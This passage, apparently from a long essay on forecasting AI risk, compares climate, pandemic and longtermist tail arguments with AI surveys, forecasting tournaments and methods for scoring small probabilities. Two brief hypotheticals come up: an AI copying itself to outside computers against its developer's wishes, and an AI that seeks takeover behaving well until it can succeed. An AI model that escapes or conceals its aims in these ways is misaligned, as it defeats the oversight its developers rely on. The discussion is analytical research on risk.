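In his simple model, consumption is 1/(1 + T) after T degrees of warming, so 10°C of warming cuts consumption by 91%. With η = 2, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is 13 under the exponential distribution and infinite under the power law. He then holds this value constant once losses reach a limit, and the next table shows the result for several limits.

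| Value stops rising when losses reach | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 86% of consumption | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 13.0 | infinite |

If the limit is low enough, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for cutting emissions, because it makes moderate warming more likely. Pindyck concludes from this that assuming heavy tails is not automatically more cautious. The lower rows support Weitzman, since raising the limit from 99% to 99.9% increases the answer almost fivefold, and there are no economic data on a 99% loss of consumption.

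The same dispute would arise over an AI catastrophe that damages civilisation without ending it. People who count only extinction consider only the far end of the tail. Anyone who also counts a 50% loss of output needs a probability for that loss, which may account for most of the expected harm.

### Arbitrary inputs in climate-economic models

In his 2013 paper, Pindyck criticises integrated assessment models, which link emissions, temperature and economic output. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Nordhaus's 2008 model implied about $20 a ton or less, while the 2007 *Stern Review*, led by the British economist Nicholas Stern, implied more than $200. Pindyck attributes the difference to the inputs, and writes that either economist would have come close to the other's result by using the other's assumptions.

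The discount rate, which converts future losses into present ones, has a large effect. In a simple growth model it is:

R = δ + η × g

Here δ is the rate at which people discount the future merely because it is later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η now also measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer generations. Nordhaus chose δ = 1.5% and η = 2 to match market data, which gives a discount rate of about 5.5% if consumption grows 2% a year. Stern chose δ close to zero on ethical grounds and η = 1, which gives about 2% with the same growth. A loss of $1 million a century from now is worth about $4,700 today at Nordhaus's rate and $138,000 at Stern's.

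Pindyck also objects to the damage functions, which convert warming into lost output, because he sees no theory or data behind them. He says modellers can use such models "to obtain almost any result one desires". Many modellers respond to uncertainty by giving each parameter a distribution and running thousands of simulations. Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018) reprints his reply that nobody knows the right distributions, or even the right equations. He would rather vary a few important inputs one at a time, so readers can see the effect of each.

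Models that forecast AI have the same weakness when their structure is uncertain. The AI 2027 simulations drew values for many parameters at random, but this could not reveal that the code calculated research speeds wrongly or that the model left out diminishing returns. Such simulations, including Roodman's, measure only how much the result varies if the equations are correct.

Still, the comparison is somewhat unfair to arrival forecasts. The discount rate depends on whether to value future generations less, which is an ethical question that no observation will answer. A forecast of when AI will automate coding has no such input, and researchers will eventually be able to check most of the inputs it does have, as Crox did for Davidson's growth rates. A catastrophe forecast is more like the damage function, because both extend to conditions that nobody has observed.

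### How a prior produced a heavy tail

Climate sensitivity, S, is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman based his probabilities of extreme warming on 22 published studies of S. Each study gave a value that S had a 5% chance of exceeding, and these values averaged 7°C. He then allowed for further releases of greenhouse gases as the planet warms, and estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

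Nordhaus objected to averaging the studies' upper limits. If one study has ten observations and another has ten thousand, the combined estimate should be slightly more precise than the larger study's, but averaging gives the small study half the weight. The upper limits of separate studies are a fair guide to the upper limit of all the evidence only if the studies use the same data.

The studies' own assumptions were also a problem. In *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity*, Annan and Hargreaves (2011) note that most of the recent estimates gave S a significant chance of being extremely high, such as more than 5% for values above 6°C (abstract reproduced in Curry, 2011, *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*). They blame the popular uniform prior, which gives every value of S equal weight up to a limit that the analyst chooses.

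An invented example shows how such a prior can create a tail. Scientists can estimate how much extra heat the Earth sends into space for each degree of warming. The less it sends, the more it has to warm, so this is effectively a measurement of 1/S. Suppose they find that 1/S is 0.33 per degree, with a standard error of 0.1. The best estimate of S is then 3°C. A sensitivity of 20°C corresponds to a 1/S of 0.05, and one of 100°C to 0.01. These differ by less than half the standard error, so the data can barely distinguish between them, and the posterior in that region mostly follows the prior.

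| Prior | Chance that S is above 6°C | Value that S has a 5% chance of exceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on S up to 10°C | 17% | 8.2°C |
| Equal weight on S up to 20°C | 25% | 13°C |
| Equal weight on S up to 100°C | 37% | 66°C |
| Equal weight on 1/S | 5% | 5.9°C |

All four rows use the same measurement. In the first three, the choice of upper limit changes the answer more than most new data would. The last row needs no upper limit, but putting equal weight on all values of 1/S is not neutral either, because it favours low sensitivities.

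Under a uniform prior, climate sensitivity had a more than 5% chance of exceeding 6°C. When Annan and Hargreaves replaced that prior with ones they considered reasonable, the heavy tail disappeared. Carbon Brief's *A tail of climate sensitivity* quotes them as saying that the value that sensitivity had a 5% chance of exceeding was then "close to 4°C, and certainly well below 6°C".

Analysts can make the same choice without noticing it. *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2020) showed that many estimates based on informal methods are equivalent to Bayesian ones with an unstated prior.

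For AI, the lesson applies most directly to truncated priors on arrival dates, which depend heavily on the cut-off, and to estimates of when time horizons might become infinite, which mostly reflect the forecaster's prior. In both cases, a forecaster can change the prior and check whether the tail remains.

Climate scientists could narrow the tail in a way that AI forecasters mostly cannot, by combining physical models, thermometer records and evidence from past climates, which have different sources of error. Nordhaus cites 18 climate models with an average sensitivity of 3.2°C and a standard deviation of 0.7°C. The models' agreement is informative partly because they share well-tested physics. Experts who answer AI surveys have often seen the same benchmark charts that modellers extrapolate, so agreement between the surveys and the extrapolations is much weaker evidence.

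### The dispute over COVID-19 forecasts

Epidemic forecasters can check their predictions against new data every day, yet *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2022) concludes that they failed badly in 2020. The causes it lists include poor data, wrong assumptions, results that were highly sensitive to small changes, groupthink, selective reporting and models that considered only one or a few dimensions of the problem.

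The *International Journal of Forecasting* published their article next to one by the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2022), who disagreed about what had gone wrong. In *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables*, they argue that a single number is the wrong kind of forecast for a pandemic, even if the data and the model are good. Taleb (2020) had summarized the argument earlier, calling pandemics "extremely fat tailed" and saying that managing risk requires knowledge of the extremes, not the averages.

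Ioannidis and Taleb agreed that forecasting had failed. Ioannidis saw forecasts as necessary but unreliable, and thought they had exaggerated the danger, according to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020). Taleb thought nobody should base decisions on single-valued forecasts of such a process.

Point forecasts of epidemics fail partly because epidemics grow exponentially. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a million-fold in 60 days, while one that doubles every four days grows about 33,000-fold. A one-day error in the doubling time therefore changes the forecast by a factor of 32. A five-year forecast of AI time horizons would differ by the same factor depending on whether they double every three months or every four.

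Taleb's other point is about severity, and it holds even though the world's population limits how many people a pandemic can kill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outbreaks with at least 1,000 deaths follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5, up to a limit of 8 billion. The median outbreak kills about 4,000 people, but the mean is about 2.8 million. A forecaster who predicted 4,000 deaths every time would be roughly right for a typical outbreak but miss nearly all of the expected harm.

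Ioannidis and his colleagues have the better argument about short-term questions. *A case study in model failure?*, by Chin, Samia and colleagues, compared four models' predictions of daily COVID-19 deaths in New York state with the actual numbers. Such checks can identify bad models within weeks, and heavy tails in the size of pandemics do not make next week's deaths unpredictable. But Taleb is more convincing on how much to prepare for the next pandemic, because a year of accurate weekly forecasts provides little information about how bad a pandemic could get.

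Each argument applies to a different part of AI forecasting. Forecasters can test and correct predictions of next year's benchmark scores as they can the daily death forecasts, though new results arrive only every few months. Predicting the harm from an AI disaster is like predicting the size of the next pandemic, except that there is no long record of past AI disasters from which to estimate the tail.

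A catastrophe forecast gives a probability rather than a point forecast of a heavy-tailed quantity, but the tail matters when someone uses that probability to estimate expected harm. The survey reported by NDTV Profit gave a 21.5% chance that, by 2030, AI will acquire dangerous capabilities that cause mass casualties or more than $100 billion in losses. If the losses above $100 billion follow a power law with an exponent of 2, they average $200 billion. If the exponent is 1.1, they average $1.1 trillion, and if it is 1 or less, the average is infinite. The 21.5% would be equally accurate in each case, so scoring such forecasts would not show which tail is right.

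### Tarsney on influencing the far future

The longest forecasts in this field concern whether an action today will still make a difference thousands or millions of years from now. Longtermists hold that such effects mainly determine what we ought to do. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses two simple models to test the objection that effects so far ahead are nearly impossible to predict.

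Both models compare an attempt to improve the far future with a project whose benefits come soon. The first has a small chance p of making a lasting difference, such as preventing a catastrophe. Later events might undo that difference, for example if another catastrophe destroys civilisation a thousand years afterwards. Tarsney assumes that such events occur at a constant yearly rate r, so the chance that the difference survives for t years is e^(−rt). The chance that it survives a millennium is almost zero if r is 1% a year, but about 90% if r is 0.01%.

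In the steady-state model, humanity stays on Earth and each year is worth the same amount v. In the cubic growth model, people eventually settle other star systems, and the space they can reach grows with the cube of time. Leaving out the delay before settlement begins and other details, the expected values are:

steady state: p × v / r

cubic growth: p × c × 6 / r⁴

Here c sets the scale of cubic growth. Because the rate r is in the denominator, small changes in r have very large effects when r is already tiny.

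| Yearly rate r | Average time the difference lasts | Relative value, steady state | Relative value, cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 1,000 | 1 trillion |

Nobody knows r, so a forecaster should average over the values it might have. Suppose she assigns 99% probability to a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 1% to a rate of 1 in a million. In the steady-state model, the lower rate supplies about 91% of the expected value. In the cubic model, it supplies all but about one part in ten billion. Very low rates also dominate the average under Laplace's rule, which is why the mean wait for AGI was infinite.

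Tarsney deliberately chose several assumptions that are unfavourable to longtermism, including ones about the speed of space travel and how much anyone can reduce the risk of extinction. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, he did this to make the objection as strong as possible. He concludes that the case for longtermism still looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value. But on some views of the world that he finds plausible at first sight, the case depends heavily on what he calls "Pascalian" probabilities, meaning minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs. Anyone who refuses to act on such chances would then need good evidence that the future will be large and that influence over it can last.

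Ignoring everything after a certain date avoids the tiny probabilities, but the choice of date largely determines the answer. If r is negligible, counting the first million years instead of the first 10,000 multiplies the total by 100 in the steady-state model and by 100 million in the cubic one. There would need to be a reason for choosing that date, such as evidence that influence rarely lasts beyond it.

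Tarsney's models show that an AI forecast can supply little of such a calculation. A catastrophe forecast helps to estimate p, because the size of the risk limits how much anyone can reduce it. It gives almost no help in estimating r, since people who survive the arrival of advanced AI might still lose everything to some other disaster 5,000 years later. A tenfold error in p changes the expected value tenfold in either model, but a tenfold error in r changes it 10,000-fold in the cubic one. Arrival forecasts avoid this difficulty, because the date when AI can first do a given task does not depend on how long its effects will last.

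## Expert judgement and how its accuracy can be checked

Carlsmith's six probabilities, Cotra's weights on her anchors and Lifland's 45% for a superexponential curve all came from judgement. Surveys and forecasting tournaments ask people directly for a forecast instead of building a model. How far to trust these forecasts depends on how accurate similar ones have been, and there are few past forecasts of distant or very unlikely events to check.

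### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published in leading AI journals and conferences to take its survey. Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have hardly changed since 2016, which makes the rounds fairly comparable.

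Respondents forecast an arrival date in one of two ways. Some receive three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and name the year by which they think arrival is that likely. Others receive three dates, including 10 and 20 years from now, and estimate the probability of arrival by each date. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through each person's three answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

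Most respondents might disagree with a headline date based on the average forecast. Suppose three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 95%, 35% and 30%. The average is 53%, so the headline date, when the average reaches 50%, would fall before 2050, although two of the three think human-level AI will probably arrive later. The median is only 35%. A later reanalysis from AI Impacts uses medians instead and plots the middle half of the individual curves to show how much respondents disagree.

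Experts tend to give later forecasts when asked for the probability of an outcome by a fixed date than when asked to name a year. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, even when the outcome is defined the same way.

### The 69-year gap

Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a much larger effect. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for "full automation of labor". AI Impacts assigns the two versions at random, so the 69-year gap can't come from optimists choosing one question and pessimists the other.

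In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asks whether respondents really expect that, once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the world will make little use of them for generations, including two in which AI does the AI research.

The questions asked just beforehand may be one cause of the gap. Respondents to the occupation version first consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name a job they expect to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who thinks about "every task" in the abstract. Researchers could test this by changing the order of the questions. The gap shrank from over a century in 2022 to 56 years in the newest round, but that is still about three times the 18 years that respondents in the newest round expected to wait for machines that can do every task.

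Neither date is a better measure of what researchers believe. Many have probably never thought about either question and work out an answer on the spot. The AI Impacts reanalysis combines answers to the two versions into one estimate, which stops people from quoting only the earlier date, but the answers it averages are still inconsistent.

### What researchers say about extinction

The 2023 survey asked about extinction in three ways, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares.

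| Chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| From future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| From future AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| From people's inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Its median estimate is nevertheless twice as high, perhaps because naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers that used a different wording. The median probability that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%.

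The spread of individual answers is much wider than any of these differences. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. In the newest survey, 1,489 people answered one of the three versions, and their mean answer was 18.2%. Portfolio reports that 51% of them gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

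The median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10% between the two rounds, but this exaggerates the change because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 49% of them say 10% or more and most of the rest say 5% or less, the median is 5%, and it can double when the share saying 10% or more rises by just two percentage points. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In the published version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, so the newest figure is at the top of the earlier range.

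The researchers who answer may also differ from those who don't. For the newest round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 responses. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) that if researchers who worry about the risk are three times as likely to respond, a survey result of 40% giving at least a 10% chance would mean about 20% among all researchers. The same assumption would reduce the newest figure from 51% to 26%, which would still leave thousands of researchers with serious concerns. The survey also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

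In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that the survey's questions presuppose existential risk. Respondents can answer 0%, so the questions do not force anyone to accept the premise, but they do bring extinction to mind. Portfolio notes that when another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with the survey's results, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

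### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent months on the extinction question, whereas a survey respondent may spend a minute on it. Hadshar reports that 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

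The extinction and catastrophe figures below come from the tournament report, which the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The AGI figures come from Hadshar and count AGI as existing if the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say it does.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
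| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AGI exists | 74.8% | 87% |

Disagreement about whether AGI will arrive explains little of the eightfold gap on extinction. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its AGI figure gives a rough chance of extinction if AGI arrives, about 0.5% for the superforecasters and 3.4% for the experts. If the superforecasters adopted the experts' 87% and changed nothing else, their extinction estimate would rise only to 0.44%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens afterwards. (Only five AI experts answered the AGI question, so their figure is not very reliable.)

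Timing could still matter, since early AGI would leave people less time to prepare. The experts gave AGI a 46% chance by 2050, and the superforecasters gave it 20.5%. But even the superforecasters' answers depended on how the organisers asked. Their much lower figure of 13% by 2070, reported earlier, came from a follow-up survey that defined AGI in terms of replacing human labour.

Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the disagreement about AI risk. The institute then tried a smaller group of 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, whom it chose because they disagreed strongly. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, that the sceptics gave 0.12%, and that neither side moved much towards the other.

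To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more probable if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best to close the gap by about one percentage point out of 20. The two groups did agree more about the very long run. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Part of their dispute is therefore about how soon such harm might come.

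### Who was right about the near term

Some of the tournament's questions have now been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) checked the forecasts against results up to mid-2025 and found that participants, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the level AI reached on three benchmarks, and to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

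| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as one surprise, they favour the experts by a ratio of only between two and four to one. If they were four independent tests, the ratio would be about 65 to one. Across all the settled questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate.

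Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. This is little help in judging their extinction forecasts, because there they disagreed mostly about what happens once AGI exists. The institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of existential risk, so a reader can't use the scores to decide which group is right about that risk.

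### The current expert panel

Since 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks computer scientists, economists, technologists and other experts for new forecasts every month and compares them with those of superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's purpose as recording what these groups believe about AI and why. Frequent questions with fixed wording and early deadlines will build the record of settled forecasts that the field lacks.

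Early evidence suggests that the panel has also underestimated AI progress. By May 2026, the best 80% time horizon had almost reached the level its experts expected by the end of the year. The public forecast less progress than the experts on 71% of questions, according to Portfolio. For instance, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%.

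Heads of AI companies expect much faster progress than the median panellist. Recent results lean towards the company heads' view, but these executives have a commercial interest in predicting rapid progress, and a forecaster who always predicts it will look accurate whenever it happens.

### The record of long-range forecasts

In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were similar to non-experts', but Grace later found an error in that comparison.

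These predictions are about the right subject, but most were single dates from people who had chosen to speak publicly, and few came with probabilities. They justify suspicion of anyone who says "in about 20 years", since people have been saying it for decades. The AI Impacts surveys do not fit this pattern well. If researchers always thought AI was equally far away, the forecast date would get later with each survey, but it moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the newest one.

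The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, has better data on a different subject, slow-moving political change. In 2023 he and his colleagues published a study of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. The experts had estimated the chance that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 or 25 years. Specialists forecast more accurately than generalists on nuclear weapons, but not on borders.

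Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten calls this study of 25-year forecasts "the lone bright spot" in a field where researchers rarely wait that long to check predictions. The study shows that specialist knowledge can help that far ahead, which is some reason not to dismiss the AI experts in favour of the superforecasters. But Tetlock chose variables that seldom change, so anyone who predicted no change would usually be right. AI capabilities change every few months, and nobody has a 25-year record of scored probability forecasts for anything like them.

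Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the wider record of long-range forecasts, meaning those of ten years or more, for Open Philanthropy in 2019. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from this record because past forecasts were often too vague to score, seldom included probabilities, and answered questions of unknown difficulty. A forecaster who is right about 80% of easy questions may be worse than one who is right about 40% of hard ones. The review mostly found that nobody had kept the records needed to judge whether long-range forecasting works, though it is sometimes used to argue that such forecasting fails.

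### Why small probabilities are so hard to check

Suppose a forecaster gives each of n independent events a 1% chance, and none of them happens. If 1% is right, the chance of this is 0.99ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject a claim when the result would have had less than a 5% chance, so the number of questions required is:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, or 299 questions

For any small probability p, this is roughly 3/p. The table includes the extinction estimates of the two groups in the tournament.

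| Stated probability | Independent questions with no event needed to reject it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% (AI experts) | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 787 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A forecast that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year could be completely wrong, and 298 years without one would still not be enough to reject it at the 5% significance level. Even testing a forecaster on 300 questions, with a 1% forecast for each event, often fails to show that the forecasts are wrong. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the events happens, in which case the test does not reject the 1% forecast.

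The Brier score barely distinguishes a small probability from zero. If events happen 1% of the time, a forecaster who always says 1% will average 0.0099 and one who always says 0% will average 0.0100, although the second forecaster calls possible events impossible. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, gives the second forecaster an infinite penalty as soon as one event occurs. Until then, the second forecaster has the better score under both methods.

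The questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI are not. Most depend on how fast the technology improves. If the outcomes of 300 questions have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, they are about as informative about the average rate as ten independent questions:

300 / (1 + 299 × 0.1) = 9.7

Questions from other fields would test whether someone is good at estimating small probabilities in general, but a person who knows how rarely volcanoes erupt may have no idea how an AI will behave. Some critics conclude that policy should ignore probabilities given for far-future AI outcomes, while forecasters have looked for other things they can check.

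### Near-term and conditional questions

The simplest substitute for checking distant forecasts is to score forecasts with close deadlines and assume that people who do well on them will also do better on distant ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the survey of 272 experts mentioned in the introduction, offers a good opportunity to do this. After three rounds of answers, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. At those probabilities, the expected number of catastrophes is at least 1.8. If the risks were independent, the chance of seeing none would be under 15%.

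The absence of a catastrophe by 2030 would therefore be evidence against these experts' forecasts, but not conclusive evidence. The forecasts assume business as usual, and only five risks stayed above 10% with practical precautions, so the experts could attribute the absence of a catastrophe to precautions. One large cyberattack might also count under several of the 24 headings, which makes the probability of no catastrophe higher than the calculation suggests.

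Good near-term scores do not show that a forecaster is right about extinction, as the tournament demonstrated. Conditional questions try to supply the missing connection. A forecaster says how likely an early event is, and what her long-term probability would be with and without it. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, and gives a 10% chance that an AI will copy itself to outside computers against its developer's wishes before 2030. If that would raise her estimate to 14%, its absence must lower it to 4%, because the two have to average to her present figure:

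0.10 × 14% + 0.90 × 4% = 5%

Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to build "conditional trees" of forecasting questions, and ranked the questions by how much their answers should change people's estimates of AI risk. Many popular forecasting questions rank low because neither answer would change those estimates much. The method also exposes inconsistent forecasters, such as one who says that every possible result would raise her estimate.

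Events can show whether the AI copied itself and whether the forecaster then revised her forecast as promised, but not whether 14% was the right probability to move to. The Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* illustrates this difficulty. In it, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems.

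Most of the experts wrongly predicted that AI would not reach that standard until 2030, when it had already done so in early 2025. Their conditional forecast of 1.5% may still be right, but checking it directly would take 199 years without such an epidemic, even if AI stopped improving.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 as a way to score forecasts on questions that nobody can settle soon, or ever. Each forecaster predicts the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters, and earns more the closer the prediction is to that median. If she believes the other group is working hard to find the truth, but cannot communicate with it, her best strategy is to work out the truth herself and expect the others to reach a similar answer.

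In tests on questions with known answers, the method produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. Two separate groups of superforecasters also reached similar estimates of how much various policies would reduce COVID-19 deaths. These results are useful evidence that the incentive makes people take care. The persuasion tournament used the method for its long-range questions.

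But the method rewards agreement, and people can agree because they share a mistake. If everyone has read that the median researcher says 5%, then 5% is a safe prediction of what others will say. Kauk put the AI Impacts extinction question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Models that agree this closely would do extremely well at predicting one another, but Kauk thinks they are probably echoing their training data, including published surveys of experts. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like.

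Forecasts of other people's opinions are also easy to misread, and the institute had to reword one such result from LEAP. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. An expert who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 25%, even if she is also certain that the scenario will not happen.

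### Ladders of smaller losses

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which began in 2026 with Tetlock's involvement, asks AI forecasters about disasters of increasing size. The economist Tim Harford describes the smallest as the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and the largest as the death of 10% of the world's population. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI causes a disaster of the largest size at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

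Smaller disasters are common enough to observe, and Harford suggests that they may be informative about larger ones. The LEAP panel's questions now cover a smaller harmful event as well as a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If forecasters predict too many or too few small disasters, people will find out within a few years and can place less trust in their forecasts of larger ones.

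Estimating the chance of the most severe AI disasters from the frequency of smaller ones requires an assumption about the tail of the distribution. Suppose that AI disasters with at least 1,000 deaths follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5. About one in 900 would then kill at least 800 million people. An analyst estimating the exponent from ten disasters would typically be off by about 0.16 in either direction, which would put the estimated share anywhere from one in 100 to one in 8,000. With data from 100 disasters, which would mean at least 100,000 deaths, the range would narrow to between one in 450 and one in 1,800.

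The ladder could also have a missing step, because there might be no medium-sized disasters before a very large one. An AI with the goal of taking over would have reason to behave well until it could succeed. Small disasters might also make a large one less likely if they led to stricter controls, as Carlsmith expected. The ladder is much better suited to accidents and misuse, where a large disaster is more like a small one with more victims. For those risks, it is probably the most useful of the substitutes, because most of its forecasts have deadlines and outcomes.

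### How good AI forecasters are

AI makes it easy to ask thousands of such questions and repeat them every week. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as those in the ForecastBench and Metaculus Cup competitions. The best are specialised systems built on language models, and general-purpose models are about six months behind them.

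This record does not cover the questions that matter most here. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions, and it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed thought that it had improved but was still below the top superforecasters. They are now testing it on a computer game similar to *Civilization*, where they can replay a situation with one thing changed and see the effect.

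Like human forecasters, AI forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress. In summer 2026, they and the top human forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open math problems, within the year. Alexander lists this among their failures. One explanation is that good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which works in most fields but not in one where scaling laws predict rapid change. Another is that the errors since 2022 all come from a single run of fast progress, so they are really one error. Only the first explanation is a reason to expect the same mistake in the next forecast.

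According to the experts Alexander spoke to, telling the AI to assume a faster timeline doesn't help, because the AI just raises its answers to every question about AI without working out what would follow. Similarly, when Kauk let language models reason for longer, their estimates of extinction risk hardly changed, although their upper bounds rose. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. But price is a crude measure of ability, and nobody knows whether the better models assess the risk more accurately or reflect different opinions about it.

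The low figures from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook therefore come from forecasters with an excellent record on short-term questions, a poor one on AI progress, and none on events decades away. Alexander suggests that removing everything an AI knows about recent decades, then asking it to forecast them, could supply some of the missing record. Researchers could score thousands of 25-year predictions in an afternoon, if they could be sure that no later knowledge had leaked in. They would learn whether the AI can predict elections, prices and inventions that far ahead, but the outcomes would not include an AI takeover.

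## Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Governments will have to decide how to regulate AI long before anyone can check the accuracy of a forecast of human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base those decisions on such forecasts. When they reissued the essay in October 2026, they wrote in a new introduction that current estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

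### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability estimate is sound: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and appeal to the forecaster's judgement.

Estimating a probability by induction requires a reference class of similar past cases. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of John Graunt, who calculated from London parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation. Car insurers also rely on past cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers they use. Political events are harder to classify. A Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced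 change of currency. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction caused by AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

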